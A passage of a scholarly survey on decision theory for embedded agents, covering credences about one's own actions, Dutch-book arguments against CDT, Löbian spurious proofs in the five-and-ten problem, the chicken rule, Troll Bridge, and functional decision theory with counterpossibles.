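|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $50 to win $56 | 0.89 | $11 | $10 |
| Pay $1 to win $5 | 0.20 | $9 | $10 |

She accepts the bet at terrible odds and refuses the one at good odds because she considers only whether the net gain makes up for the five dollars she loses by taking the smaller bill. So no single ratio of price to prize describes her willingness to bet.

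In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers an agent who bets on the option she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and the bet wins $10 if she takes the ten. At any price below $10, she does best to buy the bet and take the ten, so the ratio of her highest price to the prize is 1. If that ratio is her credence, she is certain that she will take the ten. Levi also holds that an option must be a serious possibility for the person choosing, so taking the five isn't an option for her. Rules of rational choice are supposed to narrow down a person's options, and here there would be nothing left to rule out. Levi doesn't call this a contradiction, but he thinks it would be fatal to any interesting theory of choice.

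Spohn and Levi also argue that such credences are useless. The expected value of taking one box in Newcomb's problem depends on how likely the opaque box is to be full if the agent takes only that box, not on how likely she is to do so.

In reply to the betting arguments, Rabinowicz says that a bet on one's own act changes one's reasons for doing it, so credence and betting must be less closely linked than Spohn and Levi assume. James Joyce similarly says that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure, not incoherent. This seems right, since a drop of water has a temperature even if a thermometer would warm it too much to measure it.

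Rabinowicz also objects that someone may be willing to buy a bet and take the ten together without being willing to buy the bet by itself. If she has any doubt that she will take the ten, she shouldn't pay almost $10 for a chance to win $10. Levi answers that she shouldn't have this doubt, because a person who has an option must believe she will carry it out if she chooses it. But she could believe that and still be unsure what she will choose.

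It can also be hard to avoid having these credences. Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities running in both directions between an act and something else can fix the probability of the act. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the predictor is 99% reliable in both directions: each choice matches its forecast 99% of the time, and each forecast matches the choice 99% of the time. Then

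$$P(\text{one box}) = 0.01 + 0.98\,P(\text{full}), \qquad P(\text{full}) = 0.01 + 0.98\,P(\text{one box}).$$

The only solution is one half for each, so she is committed to a 50% credence that she will take one box. Levi accepts the implication. He concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem, because it needs such probabilities, and that EDT and CDT can't disagree about it.

In Joyce's model, as Liu and Price describe it, a person's credences about her own acts play a role in her deliberation. Her confidence that she will decide on an act rises as the act comes to look better, and she normally stops deliberating when she is certain. She doesn't need the usual evidence for such a belief because holding it makes it true. Joyce concludes that a free agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. He also agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should"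 is always bad reasoning.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, argues that gaps in a person's credences would threaten basic parts of probability theory, including the ratio formula and the rule for updating on evidence. The gaps would also spread to credences about the effects of a choice. If he were choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knew that his wife would worry only if he went to Iraq, he couldn't have a credence that she would worry. His friends could have one, even though he has better evidence about his own choice than they do.

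Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident, and she doesn't have a new figure yet. They add a deeper reason that applies to decisions, from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining normally considers the weather, not her own psychology. In the same way, when she asks what she is going to do, she considers what would be best to do, and answers by deciding.

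Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, but Ramsey and Levi don't. If a person's phone predicted her choices from her past behavior, one could say that she and the phone together had credences about her acts. Liu and Price would call this harmless as long as nobody confused the phone with the part of her that takes responsibility for the decision.

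There is a good case that Joyce and Levi disagree less than they appear to. But an agent that can read its own code may be able to predict its action while it is still deliberating, and each position leaves such an agent with a different problem.

If Spohn and Levi are right, such an agent has to keep predictions of its own actions away from the part of it that decides. Rabinowicz suggests a version of the thesis in which a person has separate mental modules for belief and choice, and a programmer could build something similar. But the separation would also have to hide everything else that reveals the action, such as a reliable forecast or the state of the agent's circuits, and someone would have to tell the agent which facts count as its options.

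If Joyce is right, the agent may read its code and ignore what it learns, because whatever it comes to believe about its decision will come true. For that to hold, the agent would have to take the ten if it believed it would take the ten, and the five if it believed it would take the five. At least one of these conditionals describes something that won't happen, so the agent already needs a counterfactual about its own workings.

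If Hájek is right, an agent can keep its credences about its own actions and condition on those actions. But once it is certain which action it will take, conditioning on any other action means dividing zero by zero.

### Learning from one's own action

An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions must also decide what to infer from an action after taking it. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, study a designer who doesn't know which of several environments her agent will face, but has an expert for each, a system designed to do well in that environment. The agent weights each expert by the probability it gives to that expert's environment, picks an expert at random according to the weights, and does what that expert would do. It updates the weights as it goes along.

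For a simple example, let the environment be a hidden fair coin. The expert for heads always calls heads, and the expert for tails always calls tails. The agent gives each a weight of one half, picks one at random and calls heads. If it treats its call as ordinary evidence, its new probability for heads is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1.$$

It has become certain of the coin by guessing. Ortega and Braun have the agent treat its call as an intervention instead. The call then has probability 1 whichever way the coin landed, since the agent set it, and the result is

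$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \tfrac12.$$

Suppose the agent now gets a reading of the coin that is right 80% of the time, and the reading is tails. The agent's probability for heads falls to 0.2 under the intervention rule but stays at 1 under ordinary conditioning, where tails already has probability zero and no later evidence can raise it.

In general, let $m$ stand for an environment, $a_t$ and $o_t$ for the action and observation at time $t$, and $h_t$ for everything before that. The two rules give each environment a weight in proportion to

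$$\text{conditioning: } P(m)\prod_t P(a_t\,|\,m, h_t)\,P(o_t\,|\,m, h_t, a_t) \qquad\quad \text{intervention: } P(m)\prod_t P(o_t\,|\,m, h_t, a_t).$$

The intervention rule leaves out the factor for the agent's own actions but still uses those actions to interpret the observations. Ortega and Braun compare this to a statistician who generates artificial data from her own model. She wouldn't treat these data as new evidence about the world. But if she sends them to the source she is studying and it responds, she has to know what she sent in order to understand the response.

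The rule clearly gives the right answer about the coin, but one can also blame the error on the agent's model of itself. The factor $P(a_t\,|\,m, h_t)$ describes an expert that knows how the coin landed, whereas the agent was guessing. If the agent had inspected itself, it would have found that it calls heads half the time however the coin landed. Conditioning on its call using that probability also leaves the probability of heads at one half.

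An accurate self-model can also make the agent's action evidence. If the agent had copied its call from someone who had seen the coin, the call would be informative, and ignoring it would waste that information. Treating actions as interventions gives the right answer when the action is connected to the unknown fact only through what the agent has already observed. In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT disagree about the connection between the action and the prediction. In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz discusses the suggestion that deliberating agents should always regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. An EDT agent that accepted this would take both boxes, because it would no longer treat its choice as evidence about the prediction.

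### Demski's betting argument

Demski used bets to argue that the two ways of valuing an action should agree. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together are certain to lose money. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the agent faces the Death in Damascus problem. He can stay in the city or flee, and Death, who predicts people reliably, will be waiting wherever the agent goes. Under CDT, the agent assigns a 50% chance of escape to each option.

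When he makes his choice, Demski also offers him a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He takes it because he expects to gain 0.5. Once he has acted, he knows what he did and expects Death to have foreseen it, so he no longer expects the bet to pay. Demski then offers him 0.5 to take on a debt of 3 that he owes only if he survives, and he accepts. He has now paid 1 and received 0.5, and he loses 0.5 whether or not he survives, because the bet's payout of 3 would only cover the debt.

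A reader objected that this might not work in other cases. To exploit the agent that fears cosmic rays, one might have to offer it a bet large enough to make it go right. Going right would then be sensible, and no longer a sign of a cosmic ray. Demski answered that the bets can be tiny.

He later changed the argument so that the first bet comes before the decision. To illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a 10% chance that she will take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, her probability that the opaque box is full is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.8%.

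1. Before she decides, a bookmaker offers her a ticket. It is void if she takes both boxes. If she takes one box, she wins $1 if it is full and loses $1 if it is empty. She values the ticket at 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.01) dollars, or 9.8 cents, and buys it for 2 cents.
2. As part of her decision, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 1 cent. Under CDT, she considers taking one box while leaving the chance that it is full at 10.8%. The ticket would then be worth −78 cents, so she would rather sell. If she takes both boxes, the ticket is void and she would also rather sell.
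3. She sells whichever she chooses, and has lost a cent for nothing.

The bookmaker doesn't know anything that she doesn't. An EDT agent that took one box would still value the ticket at 98 cents, so it would keep it. Demski thinks the argument applies to any method of evaluating counterfactuals, causal or not, whose results differ from conditional expectations. He concludes only that counterfactual and conditional expectations should match, not that EDT is the better theory.

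The argument assumes that the bets don't affect the agent's action or its probability. It also assumes that the agent uses ordinary conditional probabilities when buying the ticket and interventions when selling it. The most disputed assumption is that the action has a probability above zero. A defender of CDT can say that an agent who knows how she makes decisions knows that she will take both boxes, so she gives one-boxing probability zero and wouldn't pay anything for the ticket. EDT and CDT then agree about the value of two-boxing, and Demski's argument doesn't apply to one-boxing because its probability is zero.

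Alex Mennen made a related objection by asking where the 10% comes from. If the agent chooses both boxes but explores at random 10% of the time, she sells the ticket while planning an action that voids it. The ticket had value only because exploration sometimes overrides that plan. Unless the sale also goes through on those occasions, she may still hold the ticket and win, so her loss isn't certain. Demski replied that CDT is a theory of what agents ought to do, including agents that explore, and that it recommends a losing series of bets to some of them. He added that real agents often don't know what they will decide until they have decided.

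Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In their first case, an agent following CDT makes a single choice that loses money on average. Their second case extends this to a series of bets that is certain to lose money. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a case with choices at different times in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that almost any theory faces cases like this. This weakens the claim that losing money refutes CDT, but it doesn't explain why the agent should value the same ticket in two different ways when she has learned nothing in between.

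The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski worked, quoted him as feeling that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", apart from some mathematics (MIRI 2021). But his betting argument is weaker for less likely actions. If the agent in the example had a one-in-a-million chance of taking one box, the ticket would be worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent to her, and the bookmaker could take no more than that. If she could prove that she would take both boxes, he could take nothing, and the argument would not constrain her beliefs about taking one box.

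## Proofs about one's own actions

An agent that can read its own code could compare its options without using probabilities, by looking for proofs of statements such as "if I take the ten-dollar bill, I get $10" and choosing the action with the best provable result. This avoids dividing by zero, because a logical "if" statement is true or false even when its antecedent (the "if" part) is false. But in standard logic, every "if" statement with a false antecedent is true. An agent that can prove it won't take the ten-dollar bill can therefore prove that taking it leads to $10, to nothing, or to anything else.

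### How the agent ends up with five dollars

Demski and Garrabrant use two short programs to show how this goes wrong in the five-and-ten problem. In the code below, A() is the bill the agent takes, U() is the money it gets, and the arrow means "if … then":

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
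    if the search finds one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

The programs can refer to their own and each other's code through quining, a standard programming trick. The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five is worth more. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though such a proof seems impossible because the universe simply pays the value of the bill.

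The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. With $\Box P$ for "PA proves $P$", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

In words, if PA proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then PA proves $P$. So PA proves this implication only for statements it can prove anyway. For example, let $P$ be a contradiction. Then $\Box P \to P$ is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA can't prove its own consistency unless it also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

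Now let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves $P$.
2. A long enough search finds the proof. In $P$, $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 0, so $x > y$ and the agent takes the five.
3. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "if it takes the ten, it gets $0" has a false antecedent. That makes the second half of $P$ true as well.
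5. So if PA proves $P$, then $P$ is true.
6. All of this follows from the code and elementary logic, so PA can prove it. In symbols, PA proves $\Box P \to P$.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Step 4 uses the rule that a false antecedent implies anything. This produces a spurious counterfactual, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing," which is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. PA also proves, directly from the universe's code, that the agent gets $10 if it takes the ten. The two statements are consistent, and together they imply that the agent won't take the ten.

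More thinking doesn't help because the agent has made no logical error to correct. A longer search makes the agent more likely to find the proof, while an agent that ran out of time would take the ten by default. Experience doesn't help either, since the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what it would get. Demski and Garrabrant add that doubts about the situation often make no difference. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%.

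Readers of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of part of the same work, asked why the argument doesn't equally show that the agent takes the ten. Suppose PA proves the mirror image of $P$, on which the ten yields $10 and the five yields nothing. The agent takes the ten only if it finds no proof that the five is better. But PA can't rule out that PA is inconsistent, in which case it would prove everything, including that the five is better. So the argument fails at the second step. Demski replied that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code, and that an agent that checked for the opposite inequality first would take the ten.

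### Changing the order of the search

An agent could instead have no default and act on the first proof that gives a value to both bills. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the correct values follow from the universe's code in a few lines. But if the universe is replaced with a program that provably pays the same amounts after a long and complicated calculation, a correct proof has to follow that calculation. Demski and Garrabrant expect the shortest proof to be spurious in this case, because a spurious proof can skip the calculation. Searching for short proofs first is therefore safe only in a world that is easy to predict.

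Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly how search order affects a simple agent's choice. The agent has a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down each list and records the first payoff that PA proves the action leads to. Then it takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. To check whether a proof exists, the agent uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a statement has a proof.

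What the agent records for an action is always either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. PA can prove the true payoff of each action. If it also proves a different payoff for the same action, it proves that the agent won't take that action. Every payoff then follows, and the agent gets a yes to its first question. In the five-and-ten problem, if the possible payoffs are $0, $5 and $10 and the agent breaks ties in favor of the ten, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these choices:

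| | Ten's list starts with $0 | Ten's list starts with $5 | Ten's list starts with $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five's list starts with $0 | Takes the ten | Takes the ten | Takes the ten |
| Five's list starts with $5 | Takes the five | Takes the ten | Takes the ten |
| Five's list starts with $10 | Takes the five | Takes the ten | Takes the ten |

The agent goes wrong only when it starts by asking whether the ten is worthless and is more optimistic about the five. But it can't use this table to choose its lists, because the table depends on the true payoffs. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent can guarantee the best choice whatever the payoffs are only by starting every list with the highest possible payoff. Under this strategy, if PA proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action and so have a reason to take it.

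### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a more direct way to get this effect. Before the agent compares its options, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately. Benson-Tilsen calls this playing chicken with the universe, and others call it the chicken rule.

If PA proves only true statements, it can't prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the ten, which would make the proven statement false. So the agent never has to carry out the threat. PA therefore can't prove both that taking the ten yields $10 and that it yields $0, because together these would imply that the agent won't take it. PA does prove that taking the ten yields $10, so it doesn't prove the spurious alternative, and the agent takes the ten.

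The rule prevents the agent from proving what it is about to do, even if the agent has its complete source code and an oracle for proofs. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying, and he adds that an agent able to rewrite its code might delete the rule. In a comment on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant points out that the rule also assumes the agent can draw every consequence of what it has proved. An agent with a haphazard theorem prover might prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the five". It could then reach the spurious conclusion without triggering the rule.

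One reader proposed a gentler version, in which the agent chooses a probability of taking the ten that must be above zero but can be infinitesimal. If the agent proved that the ten was worthless, it would still take it with infinitesimal probability and get slightly more than $5 on average, whereas the spurious statement implies slightly less than $5. The statement would be false, so Löb's argument would fail.

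Garrabrant replied with a case in which an agent and its twin have the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. The agent might use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the five, and conclude that it should do the same. The reader answered that the twin also has an infinitesimal chance of taking the ten, so the agent can't prove what the twin will do. That seems a fair answer, but Garrabrant also objected more generally that a source of randomness affecting only the agent's action amounts to an intervention. It therefore restores the boundary between the agent and its world that the agent was supposed to do without.

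### When proof-based agents choose well

Benson-Tilsen's guarantee holds under fairly strict conditions. The agent must have finitely many actions and a halting oracle, which no computer could provide. PA must prove only true statements, and it must be able to prove what payoff each action would yield. The payoff must also depend only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decided. This excludes, for example, an employer who pays for honest motives.

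*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that for each problem in a broader class, where the payoff provably depends only on the action, some agent in a related family does as well as any agent could. This agent needs a strong enough extra axiom about the consistency of PA, but no axioms specific to the problem. The result holds for agents that look for the highest payoffs first and for agents that use the chicken rule.

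How strong the axiom must be depends on the problem, and no single agent does best on all of them. For any agent, there is a problem that pays $10 for whichever bill that agent would leave behind and nothing for the other. The problem is fair, in that the payoff depends only on which bill is taken, yet this agent always gets nothing. A different agent, perhaps one with a stronger axiom, can collect the $10. Each fair problem has a good proof-based agent, but an embedded agent would have to know which one to be before it knew which problem it faced.

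### Probabilities for statements nobody has proved yet

Agents that act only on proofs can't weigh risks, because that requires probabilities, including probabilities for mathematical statements the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted. Logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016, assigns these probabilities. It works like a betting market in which a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. A theorem prover gradually settles sentences while imaginary traders, each an efficient program, look for patterns they can profit from. The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the price of a provable sentence approaches $1, often long before the proof is found. If nobody has computed a distant digit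 of pi and no trader can find a pattern, the price of "this digit is a 7" should be about 10 cents.

An agent can treat a statement about its own action as one of these sentences. Suppose it hasn't worked out what it will do in the five-and-ten problem. It gives a probability of 0.30 to taking the ten and 0.29 to taking the ten and getting $10, so its probability of getting $10 if it takes the ten is about 97%. It gives 0.70 to taking the five and 0.69 to taking the five and getting $5, so its probability of getting $5 if it takes the five is about 99%. If the remaining probability in each case is on getting nothing, the ten is worth about $9.67 and the five about $4.93. The agent takes the ten, although a complete analysis of its code would have given probability zero to taking one of the two bills.

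This works only while the agent is unsure about its action, and logical induction is good at removing that uncertainty because it learns to predict what the theorem prover will prove (provability induction). *Counterfactual Induction* gives this as the first reason to replace ordinary conditional probabilities with values based on the length of proofs. The idea goes back to Garrabrant's conjecture that, roughly, when "if $A$ then $B$" has a short proof and "if $A$ then not $B$" has only much longer ones, $B$ is what would happen if $A$ were true.

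Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample to the conjecture. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* then proposed a related version, but a later update reports that Eisenstat refuted that too.

### The troll under the bridge

Eisenstat's original counterexample is now better known in Demski's version, Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing is worth 10, and otherwise wades through the stream.

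Let $D$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves $D$, and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth 10.
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent crosses. It therefore proves that the payoff is both 10 and −10, which means that PA is inconsistent.
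4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves $D$, then $D$ is true. PA can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem it proves $D$.

Unless PA is inconsistent, the agent takes the stream. This is unsurprising, since it would cross the bridge only with a proof that crossing is safe, and safety depends on the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. The strange part is that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, rather than unsure what would happen. It also seems to treat the consistency of arithmetic as depending on whether it crosses.

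*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the problem to the second step, which infers from the agent's crossing that its search for a proof succeeded. The search causes the agent to cross, so the inference runs from effect to cause. In a causal model, one would cut that link before asking what crossing leads to, but nobody has an equally good way to do this for logical statements.

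The example also shows why the length of a proof is a poor guide. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs up to some maximum length. The proof that crossing turns out badly stays short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of that maximum. PA can also prove that crossing turns out well, since a computation of the agent's behavior shows that it takes the stream, which makes the antecedent false and the conditional true. But this second proof must be longer than the maximum, because the agent would cross if its search found such a proof. The conjecture therefore implies that crossing would lead to the explosion.

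### Troll Bridge with probabilities

Demski's second version is about an agent that can weigh risks. One might expect it to cross, since it can consider an inconsistency in PA very unlikely. It gives probability 1 to anything provable and probability 0 to anything refutable. It normally takes the action with the higher expected payoff conditional on taking it, and takes the stream if the two tie. To avoid dividing by zero, it follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it gives probability 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

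Suppose again that $D$ is provable and that the agent crosses. If the agent gave crossing a positive probability, it would value crossing at −10 and prefer the stream. So it must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0. That is the bad reason the troll looks for, so the agent gets −10. So $D$ is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore gives $D$ probability 1 and refuses to cross.

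The agent refuses to cross because the argument makes the explosion certain, not because it is cautious. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, it would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. With the explosion certain, it would refuse even if it lost only a millionth of a unit, because any loss is worse than the 0 it gets from the stream.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll also counts exploration as a bad reason to cross. An agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time and get 10 each time. Demski says, without giving the proof, that it eventually discovers the Löbian argument and stops crossing.

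Some readers objected that a real agent doesn't see every proof at once, so it might cross because the odds look good before it has found the proof of $D$, and the argument above wouldn't apply. Demski answers that the argument only requires the agent to respect proofs it has found and to find this one eventually. "Provable" then has to mean "provable within the agent's limits", which requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Such versions exist, but they need extra assumptions about the agent's search, so the result is less secure for realistic agents than for ideal ones.

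### Whether refusing to cross is a mistake

Demski, who calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", thinks the agent's reasoning is wrong and compares it to that of an EDT agent that won't smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. An inconsistency, like the lesion, is an internal fault that makes the agent more likely to take an action and also leads to harm.

He also gives an example from chess, in which a player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. But she believes that only bad players put their queens in danger, and that bad players would bungle the next few moves. So she concludes that she would bungle the checkmate if she made the move, and she doesn't make it. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence that she is a bad player before she has worked out whether it is a good move.

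Others defend the agent. One reader's summary makes its reasoning sound sensible: if I crossed, I would have proved that crossing was safe, so I would have proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Another defense is that an agent that takes seriously the possibility that its logic is inconsistent has no reason to regard that as beyond its influence, because if its code implies that it won't cross and it crosses anyway, its logic is inconsistent.

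Another reader agreed with Demski, but thought the mistake was for the agent itself to use the inference. An observer who knew the code and saw the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. The onlooker who saw an agent take the path associated with cosmic rays was in the same position as this observer.

The defense is much more convincing for the agent that acts only on proofs. That agent could never have crossed for a good reason, because no proof of safety was available, and Demski says he could see himself accepting its reasoning as sane. The agent with probabilities did have a good reason to cross, because the odds were in its favor. It ignores the odds only because of an argument that starts by assuming its own conclusion is provable. A defender can correctly reply that, for an ideal agent, the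 conclusion is still a theorem, but so was "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0", and few people would accept that as a reason to take the five.

Rejecting the agent's reasoning also has a drawback. Troll Bridge exploits the chicken rule, but dropping that rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to block. In Demski's later view, an agent should learn its counterfactuals from experience, and they need to be accurate only for actions it takes. An agent that had crossed many similar bridges could still expect 10 even if its logic implied −10. He accepts that its expectations may then conflict with what it can prove, and argues that any solution to Troll Bridge needs something like this.

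### Proving things about a substitute

Another proposal for solving the five-and-ten problem has the agent write a simple program that always takes the ten, substitute it for itself, and calculate the payoff, rather than ask what follows from "I take the ten". The agent then does the same with a program that always takes the five. The results are $10 and $5, and the agent cannot find a spurious proof because neither program's behavior depends on what can be proved. Benson-Tilsen notes that this would give the right values in all the problems his theorem covers.

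He wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction, so he doesn't adopt the method. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, replacing the agent with a program that always cooperates doesn't change the twin's program, so the agent defects, as it would under CDT. The agent can also do badly against an opponent that reads its code and cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on the opponent's own. Neither a program that always cooperates nor one that always defects meets this condition, so the agent expects the opponent to defect in both cases, and defects too.

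The method also needs a universe with a marked place for the agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who can put different agents into a problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". Whoever writes down the five-and-ten problem makes this division by giving the agent and the universe separate programs. An agent inside the world would first have to find every place where its own program, or something equivalent, affects what happens.

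## Supposing that one's decision procedure gave a different output

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to cover all of those places at once. The agent supposes that its existing program gives a different output, instead of replacing the program with another one. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) sums up the rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm".

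Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both add 6288 and 1048, and both show 7336. Neither affects the other, and they may have different designs, but if the sum were different, both displays would be too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors aren't linked this way, because buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. Copies of an agent, and accurate predictions of her, depend on her decision function in the same way that the displays depend on the sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) bases its version of the theory on the same notion.

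### Where the two theories cut the model

FDT uses the same surgery as CDT, but on a different variable. Let $A$ be the agent's physical action, and let $F$ be the output of her decision function for her present beliefs and observations. The two rules are then

$$\text{CDT: } \arg\max_a E(U\,|\,do(A = a)) \qquad\qquad \text{FDT: } \arg\max_a E(U\,|\,do(F = a))$$

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, one arrow runs from $F$ to the agent's action and another from $F$ to her twin's action. With $p$ for the probability that the twin cooperates, the two cuts compare as follows:

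| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sets | Her own action | The output of the decision function |
| What the cut disconnects | Her action from the function | The output from whatever determines it |
| The twin's action | Stays as it was | Changes with hers |
| Value of cooperating | $1,000,000 × $p$ | $1,000,000 |
| Value of defecting | $1,000,000 × $p$ + $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Choice | Defect | Cooperate |

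Setting $F$ also gives a value to an output the agent knows she won't choose, which conditioning can't do. Suppose she is certain that she and her twin will both cooperate. If she supposes that her procedure outputs defection instead, her twin defects too, so she expects only $1,000 from defecting, rather than an extra $1,000 on top of what she'd get by cooperating.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that a CDT agent imagines her body doing one thing while her decision function outputs another, like a calculator that shows 3159 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, answers that defenders of CDT can instead suppose that the function outputs the other action and that the predictor got it wrong. That works for Newcomb's predictor, who does make mistakes, but an exact twin would act differently only if one of the two malfunctioned.

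EDT also recommends cooperating with a twin, but it differs from FDT in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Under EDT she pays, because people who get the letter and pay never have termites.

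Paying doesn't remove termites. If one house in ten has them, a homeowner disposed to pay loses $100,900 on average, compared with $100,000 for one disposed to refuse. An FDT agent refuses because her decision function affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites.

### When the supposition contradicts arithmetic

A deterministic function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the twins' function outputs "cooperate", there is no possible world in which it outputs "defect" for the same input. To evaluate defecting, an FDT agent therefore needs a logical counterfactual, a supposition that a computation gives an output it logically cannot give. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles, and some hold that all of them are true. On that view, "if the function output 'defect', the twin would cooperate" and "if the function output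 'defect', the twin would defect" are both true, so the agent can't use either to decide.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph of what depends on which mathematical facts. They have no method for inferring such a graph, and they acknowledge that Pearl's framework may not be able to represent it properly.

Schwarz has three more specific worries:

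- When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents did the same, they could derive any payoff for any output they don't give, as in the spurious proofs about the ten-dollar bill.
- An agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while it makes the supposition. But basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's probabilities no longer obey the usual laws.
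- The supposition is about a function in general and not about an event at a particular time. If the function gave a different output for one problem, would it also do so for similar problems? If so, an agent might choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and at thinking about how those predictions depend on their own actions. But nobody has settled the twin prime conjecture, whereas an agent that has already computed its own output still needs to compare that output with the alternatives.

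Yudkowsky and Soares find that it doesn't help to suppose instead that the agent used a different function, although that is at least possible. Newcomb's predictor has studied the function the agent really uses, so giving the agent another function doesn't change the prediction. To make the prediction change with the function, one has to suppose that the predictor predicts as if the real function behaved differently, which is the original supposition again.

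Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most people don't need counterpossibles to follow FDT. Just as "the mayor" can mean the person who is mayor now or whoever would be mayor in an imagined situation, "her decision procedure" can mean the procedure she actually has or whichever one she would have in that situation. On the second reading, supposing that her procedure outputs "defect" means imagining a possible world in which she has a different procedure. Schwarz had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use a supposition like this. Kocurek thinks it gives the recommendations they want in the standard cases, and that it suits people, who rarely know what procedure they follow. It doesn't suit an agent that has read its source code and remains certain of it throughout the supposition.

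On this reading too, supposing that the agent had a different procedure gives her twin that procedure only if the supposition also changes whatever made them alike. The chess player faced the same problem when she had to decide whether to imagine a miracle just before her move or in her childhood.

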